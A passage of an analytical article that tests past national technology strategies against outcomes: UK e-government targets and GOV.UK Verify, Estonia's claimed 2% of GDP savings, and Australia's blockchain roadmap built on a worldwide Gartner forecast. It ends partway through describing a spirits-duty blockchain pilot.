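# How well past national technology strategies predicted the payoffs of early adoption

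## What does a national technology strategy predict, and how can the prediction be checked?

A national technology strategy is a published government plan to develop or adopt a named technology. Most contain targets and an economic justification (a figure for growth, jobs, savings or competitiveness), and many include a warning about what happens to countries that come late. Governments wrote them for AI in the 1980s, for e-government (online public services) around 2000, for 5G mobile networks and blockchain (a shared digital ledger that no single party controls) in the late 2010s, and for AI again from 2016. By December 2024, 24 of the 27 EU member states had a national AI strategy, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that emerging economies adopted more than half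 of the new strategies in 2024, but cautions that such counts measure "policy intent rather than actual progress".

Many of the older plans named dates that have now passed, so readers can compare what governments expected with what they got. This is useful because the case for adopting AI quickly rests on the same kinds of figures and the same warning about being late. But the comparison only works if readers know what kind of statement each figure was.

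### Where the figures come from

Strategies for the same technology tend to look alike. Köstereli and Ergün (2024), in *Do Not Reinvent the Wheel*, compared 16 national 5G strategies, most of them from 2016 to 2019, and found that they shared a structure of a vision statement, a few priority areas, and goals under each. The priority areas included radio spectrum, infrastructure, trials in particular industries, and work on international standards. Nearly all of this is administrative, and the economic figure is there to justify it.

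Some governments produce the figure themselves. In Australia, the communications department's Bureau of Communication and Arts Research modelled the effect of 5G in *Impacts of 5G on productivity and economic growth* (2018) and concluded that it could raise output per person by up to $2,000 by 2030. The paper opens with a disclaimer that it is for consultation and does not commit the government to anything.

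Others pay for a study. The European Commission's best-known 5G figure came from a study by InterDigital Europe (part of a wireless technology developer), two consultancies and Trinity College Dublin. The British culture and digital ministry hired Deloitte to write *The impacts of mobile broadband and 5G*, a review of existing evidence, when the ministry's own programme of 5G trials was already under way.

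Consultancies also publish estimates and market forecasts that officials can borrow. IHS, a research and consulting firm, began its study of 5G with the printing press, electricity and the steam engine. These are general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy and change how people organise work. If 5G is classed with them, forecasters can count part of every industry's growth as a benefit of 5G.

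The resulting numbers do not all measure the same thing. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Gross value added (GVA) is the value of a firm's or industry's output minus the goods and services it bought to make that output. GDP equals the GVA of the whole economy plus taxes on products, minus subsidies on them. Market forecasts usually count sales instead of GDP or GVA. Köstereli and Ergün, for example, repeat a projection that private mobile networks would be a $60 billion sector by 2025. If a firm sells €100 million of network equipment and spends €70 million on parts, it has added €30 million, so comparing its sales with GDP makes its contribution look more than three times as large as it is.

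### Targets, forecasts and potential estimates

A target is an outcome a government commits to achieve by a set date. For example, *Mobile investment needs in Europe* (2026), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, restates the EU's 5G targets as uninterrupted coverage of all urban areas and major roads and railways by 2025, and of all populated areas by 2030. A government that misses a target has failed to deliver, but it has not necessarily predicted badly, because it may have set the target high on purpose.

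Targets can also change during a project. The managers of Britain's Mobile Infrastructure Project first committed to 575 phone masts reaching 60,000 premises, but ended with 75 masts reaching 7,199. Officials had cut the target to 40 masts because the first one was not achievable, and evaluators then judged the project against the lower figure, according to The Construction Index's *Audit office calls for clearer checks on major projects*. The project delivered 188% of the revised mast target but 13% of the original. A fair check therefore compares the result with the first published target and reports any revision separately.

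A forecast states what will happen by a certain date, regardless of who makes it happen. For example, Köstereli and Ergün quote a forecast that 5G would account for 20.2% of the world's mobile connections by 2025. Anyone with the connection counts can check it, and it can prove too high or too low.

A potential estimate is a figure for what a technology could yield if certain conditions hold. The Australian figure of "up to $2,000" by 2030 is one. Only a gain larger than $2,000 could contradict it, so a gain of $50, or no gain at all, would be consistent with it. The underlying estimate was easier to check. Computerworld's *Government predicts 5G-driven economic productivity boost* gave it as a range of $1,300 to $2,000, which a gain below $1,300 would contradict. The Bureau of Communication and Arts Research kept only the top of the range in the summary on its web page.

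People often repeat estimates of potential benefits as if they were forecasts. *Benefits From 5G Deployment in Europe Estimated to Reach €113.1bn Annually* (GlobeNewswire, 2016) is the press release that announced the Commission's study in September 2016. Its first sentence described a "potential annual benefit" of €113.1 billion as early as 2025, but its headline left out "potential". The trade news site Fierce Network then reported a forecast that benefits "will reach" €113.1 billion a year from 2025. The press release was partly responsible for this wording, since it also said the study's main aim was to forecast the benefits. If the benefits do not appear, defenders of the estimate can say that the conditions were not in place, and critics can reply that nobody mentioned conditions when the number was in use. A sensible check would score the number as an estimate of potential if it began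 as one, and record separately who later used it as a forecast.

### Four claims

A national technology strategy can make four distinct claims about the future, and each needs its own evidence. Each claim can be rated as met, partly met, missed or unmeasured.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | The technology will be in place by a date | Counts of masts, premises covered or services online, set against the first published figure |
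| Use | People and firms will use it | Surveys and usage records: how many, how often, for what |
| Payoff | It will raise output, jobs or savings | The change in output, jobs or budgets, minus the change that would have come anyway |
| Lead | Early countries will gain more than late ones | Payoffs in early and late countries, over enough years for the late ones to catch up |

The table excludes spending pledges because they concern inputs. The EU, for example, aims for at least €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment by 2030, which the OECD lists as a key target. A government could meet that target without making any of the four claims true.

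Rollout is the easiest prediction to check and the least informative. In its guidance for officials who appraise spending proposals, the UK government classes a road as an output and better transport connections as an outcome. By that distinction, a 5G mast is also an output.

Evidence on use can mislead when the measure is too broad. Another EU target is for 75% of businesses to use digital technologies by 2030, which include cloud services and data analytics as well as AI. Progress towards 75% would therefore show little about how many firms use AI, or what they use it for.

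Payoff claims include a date as well as a size, and a late gain still has value. British officials discount future benefits by 3.5% a year, so £1,000 five years away counts as £842 today. At that rate, a benefit that arrives five years late loses about a sixth of its value.

The claim that a country will lead is the hardest to define, partly because governments state it so loosely. In the vision statements of the large economies and 5G front-runners, Köstereli and Ergün found phrases such as "the best in the world", "a lead market" and "global leader". These phrases don't specify how to measure a lead. Often the only lead anyone measures is in rollout, such as being first to cover the country with masts. The stronger, economic claim is that being early brings a first-mover advantage, a gain that later adopters cannot fully recover. A country could enjoy a large payoff and still have no lead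 in this sense if its neighbours got the same payoff five years later at a lower price.

### Gross and net

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the technology or the strategy. Net benefit is gross benefit minus the counterfactual. British officials learn this distinction from two UK government manuals. *The Green Book* (2026) covers appraisal, which comes before a decision, and the *Magenta Book* (2026) covers evaluation, which comes mostly after it. *The Green Book* uses the term "deadweight" for outcomes that would have occurred without any intervention.

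Take an invented case. A government forecasts that a technology will add 10 billion to yearly output. Some years later, statisticians observe a gain of 6 billion in the industries concerned. Those industries were growing already, and analysts estimate that 4 billion would have come anyway. The net benefit is 2 billion, and the realised share of the forecast is

(observed gain − counterfactual gain) ÷ forecast gain = (6 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.2.

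A minister could report that the country had achieved 60% of the forecast (6 of 10 billion), while a critic using the same data could say 20% (2 of 10 billion), after subtracting the 4 billion of ordinary growth. The critic's figure is fair only if the 10 billion forecast also excluded ordinary growth. If the forecast included it, the technology was expected to contribute 6 billion, and the realised share is 2 ÷ 6, or about 33%. Checking a headline number therefore starts with finding out whether it was gross or net, which strategies do not always make clear. The result also depends on the estimate of ordinary growth. If analysts had put it at 5 billion, the critic's 20% would fall to 10%. None of these figures subtracts the cost of the programme, so a net benefit of 2 billion that took 3 billion to obtain is a loss.

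A strategy that counts every job in a new industry counts gross jobs, which can include jobs filled by people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. The Green Book gives the example of a government loan that keeps a firm open. Without the loan, another business, perhaps a more productive one, might have used the firm's workers and premises, and that lost use is a cost of the loan.

Evaluators estimate what would have happened without an intervention by finding a group or period that it did not affect, as the UK government's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex* explains. A job-training scheme can sometimes assign places at random, but a technology that reaches a whole country leaves no unaffected group inside its borders. Evaluators usually compare the country with its own earlier trend or with countries that adopted later. Both comparisons are unreliable, because recessions interrupt trends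 and late adopters differ from early ones in more than their timing.

Warnings about adopting late also depend on a counterfactual, because the cost of delay, meaning the output a country is said to lose by adopting some years later, rests on assumptions about how firms and citizens would behave if the government did less. The UK government tells its officials that business as usual "does not mean doing nothing", and that exaggerating its costs makes intervention look better than it is. It also tells them not to use changes in GDP to choose between options, because most proposals are too small to have a noticeable effect on the economy. GDP figures may still appear in the rationale for a policy. Strategies present their headline numbers there, so those numbers may not have to pass tests that apply to a single railway scheme.

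### Bias and calibration

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the predicted things happen. A forecaster who gives each of fifty predictions an 80% probability is well calibrated if about forty come true. Similarly, if a forecaster is 90% sure of each range they give, about nine in ten of those ranges should contain the outcome.

A figure of €113.1 billion with no stated probability cannot be checked for calibration. Neither can a range such as $1,300 to $2,000, unless the forecasters say how likely the true value is to fall inside it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a government that privately gave its figure a 30% chance of coming true was perfectly calibrated.

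Checking for bias requires only forecasts and outcomes. If forecasters were as likely to aim too low as too high, about half of the outcomes should fall short of the forecasts. Suppose that nine out of ten do. With even odds, nine or more shortfalls in ten would occur about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024), so this would be decent evidence of a lean towards optimism. But this calculation assumes that the ten cases are independent, and technology strategies are not, because governments copy one another, write in the same years and hire from the same few consultancies. Ten strategies for one technology may amount to only two or three independent tests.

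### How far the record can carry conclusions

The cases that follow (e-government, blockchain, 5G, two earlier waves of AI policy, and some technologies where early adoption did pay) are not a random sample. Famous failures and successes leave better records than middling programmes, so counting hits and misses among these cases cannot show the success rate of technology strategies in general. Having a strategy is also not the same as adopting early. When Köstereli and Ergün made their comparison, China and Japan had published no national 5G strategy, yet both were running trials, and China had included 5G in its five-year plan. Whether a government has a strategy can itself be a matter of degree. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint exercise by 12 national audit offices, found that some governments had approved AI strategies while others were working from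 drafts or wider digital plans.

Evaluations are also scarce. Britain has detailed manuals on evaluation, but in 2019 only 8% of its spending on major projects, £35 billion out of £432 billion, had robust evaluation plans, according to the National Audit Office's *Evaluating government spending* (2021). This has since improved. A 2025 review found good-quality plans for 34% of major projects, according to the Evaluation Task Force's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026), though this is a share of projects rather than spending, and both figures count plans rather than completed evaluations. Evaluations seem to be even rarer for AI policy. The Elliott School's *Most countries are failing to report on and evaluate their AI Initiatives* summarises a study by the researcher Susan Aaronson, who found evaluations for less than 1% of 814 government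 AI initiatives from 62 countries. More than half of EU member states told the OECD that they had evaluated their AI strategies, but few have published the results.

A payoff that nobody measured should be recorded as "unmeasured", not as zero. Official statistics miss some real gains, such as the time people save when they no longer queue at a counter. The Australian 5G researchers thought their estimate was probably conservative because it did not fully include benefits to consumers and benefits outside the market. In the invented case above, 3 billion of uncounted benefits would raise the realised share from 0.2 to 0.5. Uncounted costs would lower it.

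## What did early movers in e-government gain?

Governments began planning for e-government in the late 1990s, so that people could file a tax return, claim a benefit or renew a licence without posting a form or visiting an office. They expected it to save citizens time and departments money, because a computer can process a routine form more cheaply than a clerk. Two of the most useful records come from Britain and Estonia. Britain set dated targets, and auditors followed up on them. Estonia got most of its population to use the services, and then claimed an annual payoff of 2% of GDP.

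### Britain's target of 100%

In October 1997 the prime minister, Tony Blair, announced that within five years people would be able to carry out a quarter of their dealings with government by telephone, television or computer. A policy paper in March 1999 raised the target to half by 2005 and everything by 2008. In March 2000 Blair brought the final date forward to 2005. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, Ian McCartney, the minister who told Parliament, also said that officials would start tracking the number of services online instead of individual transactions.

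Once McCartney counted services instead of transactions, departments could report fast progress without putting their busiest services online. Suppose a government runs ten services, and one of them, such as income tax, accounts for 90 of every 100 dealings with the public. Putting the other nine online would cover 90% of services but only 10% of transactions. The final target was no weaker, because the two counts agree at 100%.

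By November 2001, UK government departments had put 274 of their 520 or so services online, just over half, four years before their deadline. (The National Audit Office's press summary gives the total as 524.) But the National Audit Office's *Better Public Services through e-government* (2002) found that most of the 274 only gave people information. These included a Royal Air Force page about low-flying exercises and NHS Direct, a telephone health advice service. Only seven services, or 3% of those online, paid out grants or benefits. The report also says that none collected revenue, which seems to conflict with the online tax and VAT returns it mentions in the same passage.

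The auditors also saw that a department would save money when enough people switched to the online version for it to shrink the paper one. If few people switched, it would pay for both. A department could therefore meet the target in full and save very little, so the auditors suggested adding a measure of take-up. There was reason to expect low take-up, since only 7% of people in the lowest income group had internet access at home, against 71% in the highest. French officials had similarly concluded from their own programme that the expected efficiency gains may be overstated where a government has to keep its old channels open.

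Progress then slowed. In late 2002, 63% of services were online, a minister told MPs (Hansard, 2003). By December 2004 the share was 75%, and the government had already downgraded its target to an "aspiration", according to Public Finance's *Whitehall focus Full e-government not ready by 2005* (2004). The Cabinet Office, which ran the programme, still expected to reach 96% by the end of 2005. That required a rise of 21 percentage points in one year, after 12 in the previous two. This was possible, since departments often finish projects just before a deadline, but the Cabinet Office had conceded a year early that 26 services would miss the date. Its list had also grown from about 520 services to 657, so the percentages for different years aren't fully comparable. The rollout claim was partly met.

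### What Britain could show for the money

Use varied widely between services. In 2004, 65% of university applicants applied electronically and people completed 79% of vehicle registrations online, which were high figures for the time. But *Are we e-fficient?* (Grossman, 2004) cites a survey, by then nearly a year old, that found only 22 of Britain's several hundred councils let residents pay a bill or a fine online. Grossman also reports that people filed 1.1 million self-assessment tax returns online in the year to April 2004. Without the total number of returns, a reader can't tell how close the Inland Revenue was to its 50% take-up target.

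Savings are much harder to establish, because departments mostly did not record what the old services had cost. Without such figures, nobody could later calculate a net benefit. Of 20 departments whose plans the auditors examined in 2002, 14 raised the need for better estimates of costs and benefits, and departments generally lacked baseline data. In a separate review that year, the National Audit Office found that the government had no method for working out the costs and benefits of online services, and no central data on how much people used its websites.

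Even the e-government programme's cost is unclear. People sometimes put it at £6 billion, a figure from a minister's answer in June 2003 that the government was investing about that much in information and communications technology over the coming year (Hansard, 2003). That covered government computing generally, most of which would have gone ahead without any target for online services. According to the National Audit Office, the money specifically for getting central government online was an additional £1 billion over three years from April 2001. Neither sum includes everything departments spent from their ordinary budgets.

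The British government still lacked good data on the cost and use of its websites. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sixteenth Report* of the 2007–08 session estimated that the government spent £208 million a year on delivering services and related information online. But IT Pro's *Government lacks 'net understanding* reported that a quarter of government bodies could not tell the committee what their websites cost, and 40% of those that gave a figure could only estimate it. Only 16% had solid data on how well people were using their sites. The general payoff that Britain claimed therefore has to count as unmeasured.

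At least one body, the Land Registry, was an exception. It records who owns property, and it cut its cost per unit of work from £27 to £22 in real terms. As many as 12 members of staff had handled each registration, but after the Registry redesigned the process, one person could do it in all but the most complex cases. The auditors valued the saving in processing costs at £52 million over four years. Some of that may reflect a busy housing market, which spreads fixed costs over more applications. Still, the Registry knew its costs beforehand and changed how its staff worked, and most departments had done neither.

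In January 2025, the British government's *State of Digital Government Review* put the savings and productivity gains still available from full digitisation at more than £45 billion a year. This is an estimate of potential gains, like the "up to 10 per cent" of running costs that auditors quoted from private companies in 2002. Perhaps the early programme left most of its potential unused, or the potential has grown as the technology has improved, or both. The government was promised large savings from going online by 2005, so it should probably find out what prevented them before it estimates them again.

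### GOV.UK Verify, a forecast with numbers attached

A better test of a British payoff forecast came in the following decade, because this time officials wrote down numbers. The Government Digital Service (GDS), a team in the Cabinet Office, built GOV.UK Verify so that people could prove who they were online. Users picked a private company, such as Barclays or the Post Office, which checked their identity and gave them a login for many government services. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) gives both GDS's forecasts, mostly from its October 2016 business case, and the actual results.

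| Measure | GDS forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million by February 2019, on course for 5.4 million by April 2020 |
| Government services connected | 46 by March 2018 | 17 in March 2018, 19 in February 2019 |
| People who succeed in signing up at one attempt | 90% | 48% |
| Benefits over the four years to March 2020 | £873 million | £217 million (GDS's revised estimate) |
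| Income from public bodies in 2017–18 | £19 million | £1.3 million billed |

On the 2018 trend, Verify would have reached about 22% of its forecast number of users. In April 2016 it had 660,000 users, less than half of the 1.4 million that GDS had forecast six months before. GDS responded by lowering only the early part of its forecast. Its October 2016 business case cut the expected number for April 2018 from 12.4 million to 6.8 million, but still forecast 25 million two years later. GDS treated weak demand as a delay that faster growth would make up for. Verify had 2.1 million users in April 2018.

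Low use then damaged the finances. GDS paid companies about £22 for each full identity check and had expected the price to fall as use grew, but use grew too little and the price stayed above £20. GDS also planned to recover its costs by charging departments, but only the tax authority, HMRC, paid. Six other public bodies left invoices worth £2 million unpaid, including one invoice that the Cabinet Office had sent to the wrong address.

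The revised benefit of £217 million is doubtful, since the auditors could neither replicate nor validate it. About two-thirds of it, £148 million, is money that the Department for Work and Pensions supposedly saved by not building its own identity system for Universal Credit, the main working-age welfare payment. GDS claimed £37 million a year for this, which is right only if the department would otherwise have spent that much every year on an alternative. The department had planned for 90% of claimants to prove their identity online, but only 38% of those who tried with Verify could do it. It expected to spend around £40 million over ten years on manual checks.

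GDS originally forecast £873 million of benefits for £212 million of costs, or about £4 back for every £1, but the payoff fell far short of that. With £217 million of benefits, the programme would have roughly broken even if costs had matched the plan. The reported costs also left out what departments spent adapting their systems, and GDS classed all the benefits as ones that would not necessarily reduce any budget.

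Verify's weak point was the assumption that departments would adopt it, and the business case process did little to correct that assumption. GDS wrote five business cases for Verify and its predecessor, and all of them concluded that the benefits justified going ahead. The expected number of connected services fell from 100 in 2014 to 50 in 2015 and 46 in 2016. Officials and outsiders reviewed the programme more than 20 times. The software worked, and government reviewers called it "an innovative technical success" in 2017. But HMRC kept its own login system, partly because Verify could not handle businesses or accountants acting for clients, and nobody had required departments to switch early on. In October 2018 the government announced that it would stop funding Verify in March 2020.

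### Estonia's 2% of GDP

In Estonia, the claims about the rollout and use of e-government were eventually met. The country made an electronic identity card compulsory and issued the first ones in 2002. The card lets people prove their identity online and sign documents with a legally valid digital signature. It is supported by X-Road, a system that lets public bodies and companies securely look up data in each other's databases. *Estonian e-Government Ecosystem* (Vassil, 2015), a background paper for the World Bank, reports that Estonians filed 95% of income tax declarations online by 2014.

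Electronic use of Estonia's ID card stayed low for almost five years and took off only in late 2007. Vassil attributes the delay to a lack of things to use it for. Banks and telephone companies helped by paying for a programme that taught 100,000 people, about a tenth of adults, to use computers and the internet. Banks then pushed customers towards the card. The tax office gave people a reason to file online by paying their refunds in under a month, against three to six months for people who filed on paper. Britain's auditors had recommended incentives of this kind in 2002, when few British departments offered any.

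The payoff claim is much less solid than the use figures. In its promotional brochure, e-Estonia, the country's marketing brand for its digital state, attributes a saving of "at least 2% of state GDP" to digital signatures. The Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit, cites the Estonian government for the same 2% but ties it to the working time saved by digital services as a whole, mainly through X-Road and the identity card. The Global Entrepreneurship Network presents the figure as something "research has found". The first two claims can't both be right, because signatures are only one part of the digital state, and if they alone save 2%, the whole must save more.

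The origin of the 2% is hard to trace. The consultancy ACT Global puts the saving at €754 million for 2023, but it may have simply taken 2% of that year's GDP instead of measuring the saving separately. Estimates of the working time saved also differ. The Centre for Public Impact gives about 820 years annually, while one edition of the brochure gives more than 2,000 and another more than 1,000.

Vassil is unusual in showing a calculation, and it is worth following. In 2014 officials and citizens made about 113 million queries through X-Road (he leaves out the larger number that computers made automatically). He assumes that each query replaced a physical visit or exchange and saved 15 minutes. That gives

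113 million × 0.25 hours ≈ 28 million hours,

or about 3,225 years of people working around the clock. (His text gives 2.8 million hours, but his total of 3,225 years requires 28 million.) Vassil says openly that there is no way to check the 15 minutes against data, so he also shows results for 5, 30 and 60 minutes. He regards 15 as cautious and thinks the true average is probably closer to 30.

The think tank Praxis valued 11,000 working days at about €504,000, using average wages in 2011, or roughly €5.70 an hour. At that rate, Vassil's 28 million hours are worth about €160 million. That is around 0.8% of Estonia's 2014 GDP, which was about €19 billion going by his figures for population and GDP per head. To reach 2%, every query would have to save about 36 minutes, or somewhat less because wages rose after 2011. The 2% is therefore not absurd, given his assumptions.

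The assumption that each query replaced a visit is doubtful. There were about 87 queries per inhabitant in 2014, and it is hard to believe that the average Estonian, children included, would otherwise have gone to a government office 87 times. Many queries happen because they now take almost no effort, as when a police officer checks a driver's documents at the roadside. Vassil notes that such a check would once have taken three officers about 20 minutes, so each one seems to save a lot of time. But without X-Road the police would presumably have run far fewer checks. The extra checks may be valuable, but they don't save time that anyone was previously spending.

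The claim is less plausible when it credits digital signatures. Estonians signed digitally about 35 million times in 2014. *Digiallkirja kasuteguri uuring & tasuvusanalüüs*, Goudin's 2011 study of the costs and benefits of digital signatures, found that signing a document by hand took about 15 minutes at the University of Tartu and 30 minutes at the engineering firm Eltel Networks, the two organisations it analysed. If every digital signature saved 15 minutes, the total would be worth about a quarter of 1% of GDP at the same wage, and 30 minutes would bring it to about half of 1%. Reaching 2% would take nearly two hours per signature. Savings on paper and postage, which Goudin also counts, would close some of that gap but surely not most of it.

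*Impact assessment of the Estonian e-government services* (Kalvet, Tiits and Hinsberg, eds., 2013) was more cautious than Estonia's marketing. The study, conducted by the Institute of Baltic Studies and Praxis for the government, covered 15 online services. Users reported saving a lot of time, most of all when setting up a company or filing taxes. For 12 of the 15 services, 80% of respondents found the online version considerably easier. But most of the agencies had never analysed how much time or money a transaction took, online or offline, so the researchers concluded that estimates of total savings were "highly inaccurate".

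Praxis did publish euro figures for three of the services:

- Online voting in the 2011 parliamentary election saved voters time worth about €504,000.
- Paperless services at the Road Administration saved about €1.9 million in 2011.
- Online tax filing saved companies about €726,000.

Together these come to a little over €3 million, while 2% of GDP in 2014 was about €385 million. The comparison covers only three services and leaves out health records, prescriptions, banking and much else. Still, tax filing is among the most used services in the country, and to reach 2% of GDP the remaining services would need to save more than a hundred times as much as these three combined. Not all such gains reach the state's budget. Online voting had brought the government no direct savings by 2013, because polling stations were spending as much as before. Estonian users do benefit from digital services,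 but the size of the benefit has not been measured.

### Did being early put anyone ahead?

Estonia is the best candidate for a lasting lead, because it moved early and people used what it built. The Centre for Public Impact notes that it ranked first in Europe for digital public services in the European Commission's 2017 index. By September 2018 Finland had overtaken it. Drechsler, a professor at Tallinn University of Technology, points out in his essay *Pathfinder* (2018) that Estonia was then often in the top five of the standard overall rankings but first in none. He contrasts a "fairy tale" version of the country, in which "lots of resources are saved", with a more accurate one in which "some resources are beneficially redirected".

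Kalvet and colleagues give reason to doubt that Estonia's lead was worth much economically. Apart from online voting, the identity card and X-Road, they judged its services relatively easy to copy, but hard to sell because each was built around Estonian laws and institutions. A country that started five years later could get most of the same benefits, and Estonia would earn little from having gone first. Estonian companies could win contracts to write new software abroad, but the researchers expected these exports to remain modest.

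The growth figures don't support the idea that a digital lead brought economic gains either. Estonia's GDP per head rose from 45% of the EU average in 2000 to 67% in 2008, while it was building its digital state, but this fast growth came before most of the use of its digital services. The identity card was little used until late 2007, and X-Road queries surged only from 2010. The OECD reports that Estonia's labour productivity growth had been impressive since the 1990s but slowed after the global financial crisis, just as use was taking off. It points to other causes of the earlier gains, including integration into world trade and capital markets. Kattel and Raudla, in *Estonia's radical transformation*, also argue that the economic and digital successes had different origins and largely different people behind them.

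None of this disproves the 2% figure, though. A saving of 2% of GDP that builds up over 15 years adds a little more than a tenth of a percentage point to growth each year, which is too small to detect in the national accounts of an economy that shrank by 14.7% in 2009 alone.

Rich countries score higher on rankings of online government services because they have better networks, more educated citizens and more money to spend on websites. This makes it hard to tell from the rankings whether online services raise incomes or growth, although comparing many countries should reduce the effect of any one country's recessions. In the United Nations' index, telecommunications infrastructure and education each make up a third of the score, and online services only the remaining third. The index would therefore correlate with income even if online services did nothing for the economy. When consultants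 ranked 22 countries in 2001, Canada, Singapore and the United States came out ahead of Britain, and all three were already rich. The British auditors noted that even in the leading countries, fewer people and businesses were using online transactions than expected.

Researchers can reduce the problem by asking whether countries grow faster after their own scores improve, allowing for their starting income. But a government that digitises its services is often reforming its taxes, courts and trade rules in the same years, and the ranking can't separate the effects of these changes. The result also depends on the years chosen. Estonia, which has one of the most digitally advanced governments in the world, grew by about 7% a year from 2000 to 2008, which would make early e-government look like an excellent investment. Its GDP per head then fell from almost 89% of the OECD average in 2021 to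 78% in 2025, after three years of recession, according to the OECD. Judged on those years alone, the same investment would look like a poor one.

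## What became of the forecasts behind national blockchain strategies?

The online services in Britain and Estonia all relied on a trusted body, such as a land registry or tax office, to keep the official record. A blockchain instead spreads the record across many computers, each holding a copy of the same ledger. New entries arrive in batches, called blocks, and a block joins the ledger only if most of the computers agree that it is valid. Each block carries a code computed from the block before it, so changing an old entry breaks the links after it and makes that copy differ from the others. Bitcoin, a currency with no central bank, made the method famous. In the late 2010s governments hoped it could also replace, or at least reduce, the intermediaries and checks used for verification elsewhere in the economy, including the clearing houses that settle share trades, the certificates that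 follow goods across borders, and the identity checks that every bank repeats for every new customer.

### Whose US$175 billion?

Australia's blockchain strategy started with the Australian Government's *Advancing Australia's blockchain industry* (2019), in which ministers said that a national roadmap and A$100,000 would help the industry become "a global leader". The A$100,000 was to send companies to a conference in New York. The government had already given A$700,000 to its digital agency to look into blockchain for government payments, and A$350,000 to a standards body.

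Australia's strategy, *The National Blockchain Roadmap*, was published by the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources in February 2020. Its main economic forecast was that blockchain would generate over US$175 billion in annual business value by 2025 and over US$3 trillion by 2030. The department took this forecast from Gartner, a research and advisory firm, and put it under the heading "The blockchain opportunity for Australia", without mentioning there that it covered the whole world. In a press release a few months earlier, Gartner (2019) had described its 2030 figure as "worldwide".

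Some reporters mistook the worldwide forecast for a target for Australia alone. Brave New Coin's *Australia releases blockchain roadmap* reported that the government aimed to generate US$175 billion "for Australian businesses" by 2025 and more than US$3 trillion by 2030, about twice Australia's annual GDP of roughly US$1.4 trillion at the time. iTnews' *Feds reveal national blockchain roadmap* correctly reported that Australia hoped to secure "its share" of the total.

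Australia's share would have been much smaller. The country produces roughly 1.6% of the world's output, and 1.6% of US$175 billion is US$2.8 billion. The equivalent figure for 2030 is about US$48 billion. A government that expected Australia to do better than average could have argued for more, but it would have needed some analysis to support the claim. The department planned a full economic analysis of two of its recommended uses as a later step, between 2020 and 2025.

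The other figures on the same page of the roadmap don't measure Australian gains either. Gartner predicted that by 2023 blockchain would support the movement and tracking of US$2 trillion of goods and services a year worldwide. Unnamed analysts predicted that financial firms would save US$15–20 billion a year by 2022. The only Australian figure, A$1.68 billion, was an estimate of what food and wine producers lost to counterfeiting and substitution in 2017, and the department claimed only that blockchain could "help to address" this problem.

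### How much the forecast was worth

The figure was already old when Australia used it. In June 2019 Gartner (2019) called it "a recent forecast", but Unlock Blockchain (2017), a trade news site, had published the same two numbers in October 2017. Companies ran trials in between, but the estimate did not change.

Gartner also published conflicting versions of its forecast. In June 2019 it put the value added by 2025 at slightly more than US$176 billion. In October it predicted US$3.1 trillion of new value by 2030, "half of it by 2025", or about US$1.55 trillion, nearly nine times the June figure. The October number may have been a running total and the June number a figure for one year, but that hardly reconciles them. It would take almost nine years at the full US$176 billion to add up to US$1.55 trillion, and the yearly value was supposed to be still climbing towards that level. Even under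 the lower forecast, value had to grow about 77% a year for five years to get from US$176 billion in 2025 to US$3.1 trillion in 2030.

In Gartner's June press release, one of its research directors also warned that many chief information officers (the executives who run a company's computing) overestimated what blockchain could do and how soon it would bring returns. The department had seen this release, which it cited in the roadmap's passage on standards. But in the executive summary it treated doubt as the problem, suggesting that concerns about hype might "unduly limit" the appetite of decision-makers. A more basic obstacle was that the average Australian firm, according to the department's own research, scored as though it had only one of eleven good digital management practices in place. Few firms at that level seem likely to share a ledger with their competitors.

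How much value blockchain produced in 2025 is unknown, partly because statisticians don't collect data on "business value". Market researchers estimate the size of the industry instead. For the world blockchain market in 2025, GII, which resells market reports, lists US$33 billion, and CoinLedger, which sells crypto tax software, gives US$57.7 billion. Neither figure can confirm or refute Gartner's forecast of US$176 billion, since a product can be worth more to its buyers than they paid for it. By these estimates, though, buyers would have needed to get three to five dollars of value for every dollar they spent to reach Gartner's figure.

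The 2025 payoff counts as unmeasured, but judging by the evidence on use, it was probably far below the forecast. According to Gartner (2022), an average of 45% of chief information officers between 2016 and 2021 said their organisation had no interest in blockchain. Gartner later wrote of a "prolonged blockchain 'winter'" in *Blockchain Technology*. The best-known attempt to track goods with blockchain was TradeLens, a platform that the shipping company Maersk built with IBM. The two companies announced in November 2022 that they were closing it because too few of the industry's firms had joined.

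### The twelve steps

The roadmap also listed twelve "signposts" for 2020 to 2025. All are actions, such as forming a committee, looking at other countries or working with universities on course content. None includes a number, and a government could complete all twelve without any firm using a blockchain.

The early steps went quickly. The government turned its advisory group into the 13-member National Blockchain Roadmap Steering Committee (iTnews, *Australia's revamped blockchain committee named*). By October 2020 there were four working groups, and those on supply chains and credentials were due to report to the committee in early 2021 (Technology Decisions, *Two working groups established for Aussie blockchain roadmap*, 2020). There is less evidence about what happened after that, and any government review of the twelve steps as a set is hard to find.

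Australia also planned to learn from countries that used blockchain in public services, "for example Estonia". Estonia uses a related technique to protect some government records from tampering, but its X-Road data exchange is not a blockchain. Much of what Australia admired there was therefore evidence for the value of good ordinary databases.

The government funded two pilots, with grants of A$3 million and A$2.663 million, according to its list of *Blockchain Pilot Grants*. Neither was for any of the three uses that the roadmap had picked out (wine exports, educational credentials and banks' identity checks). The larger grant went to Everledger, whose founder had sat on the roadmap's advisory committee, for digital certificates that would follow critical minerals from the mine onwards. In May 2023 the company went into voluntary administration, a form of insolvency protection, after an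 investor failed to deliver promised money (Startup Daily, *Brisbane blockchain provenance startup Everledger placed in administration after funding evaporates*, 2023).

The smaller grant produced a working prototype. Australian distillers owe duty on spirits when the goods leave licensed storage, usually on sale to a retailer, and the tax office struggles to track the goods' movements. *The National Blockchain Pilot Report* (2022), by the contractor Convergence.Tech, describes a ledger shared by distillers, wholesalers and the tax office. Distillers record the spirit as they make, age and bottle it, and each container gets a digital token. When a container leaves licensed storage, a program on the ledger calculates the duty and could in principle pay it with a digital version of the Australian dollar issued by the bank ANZ.

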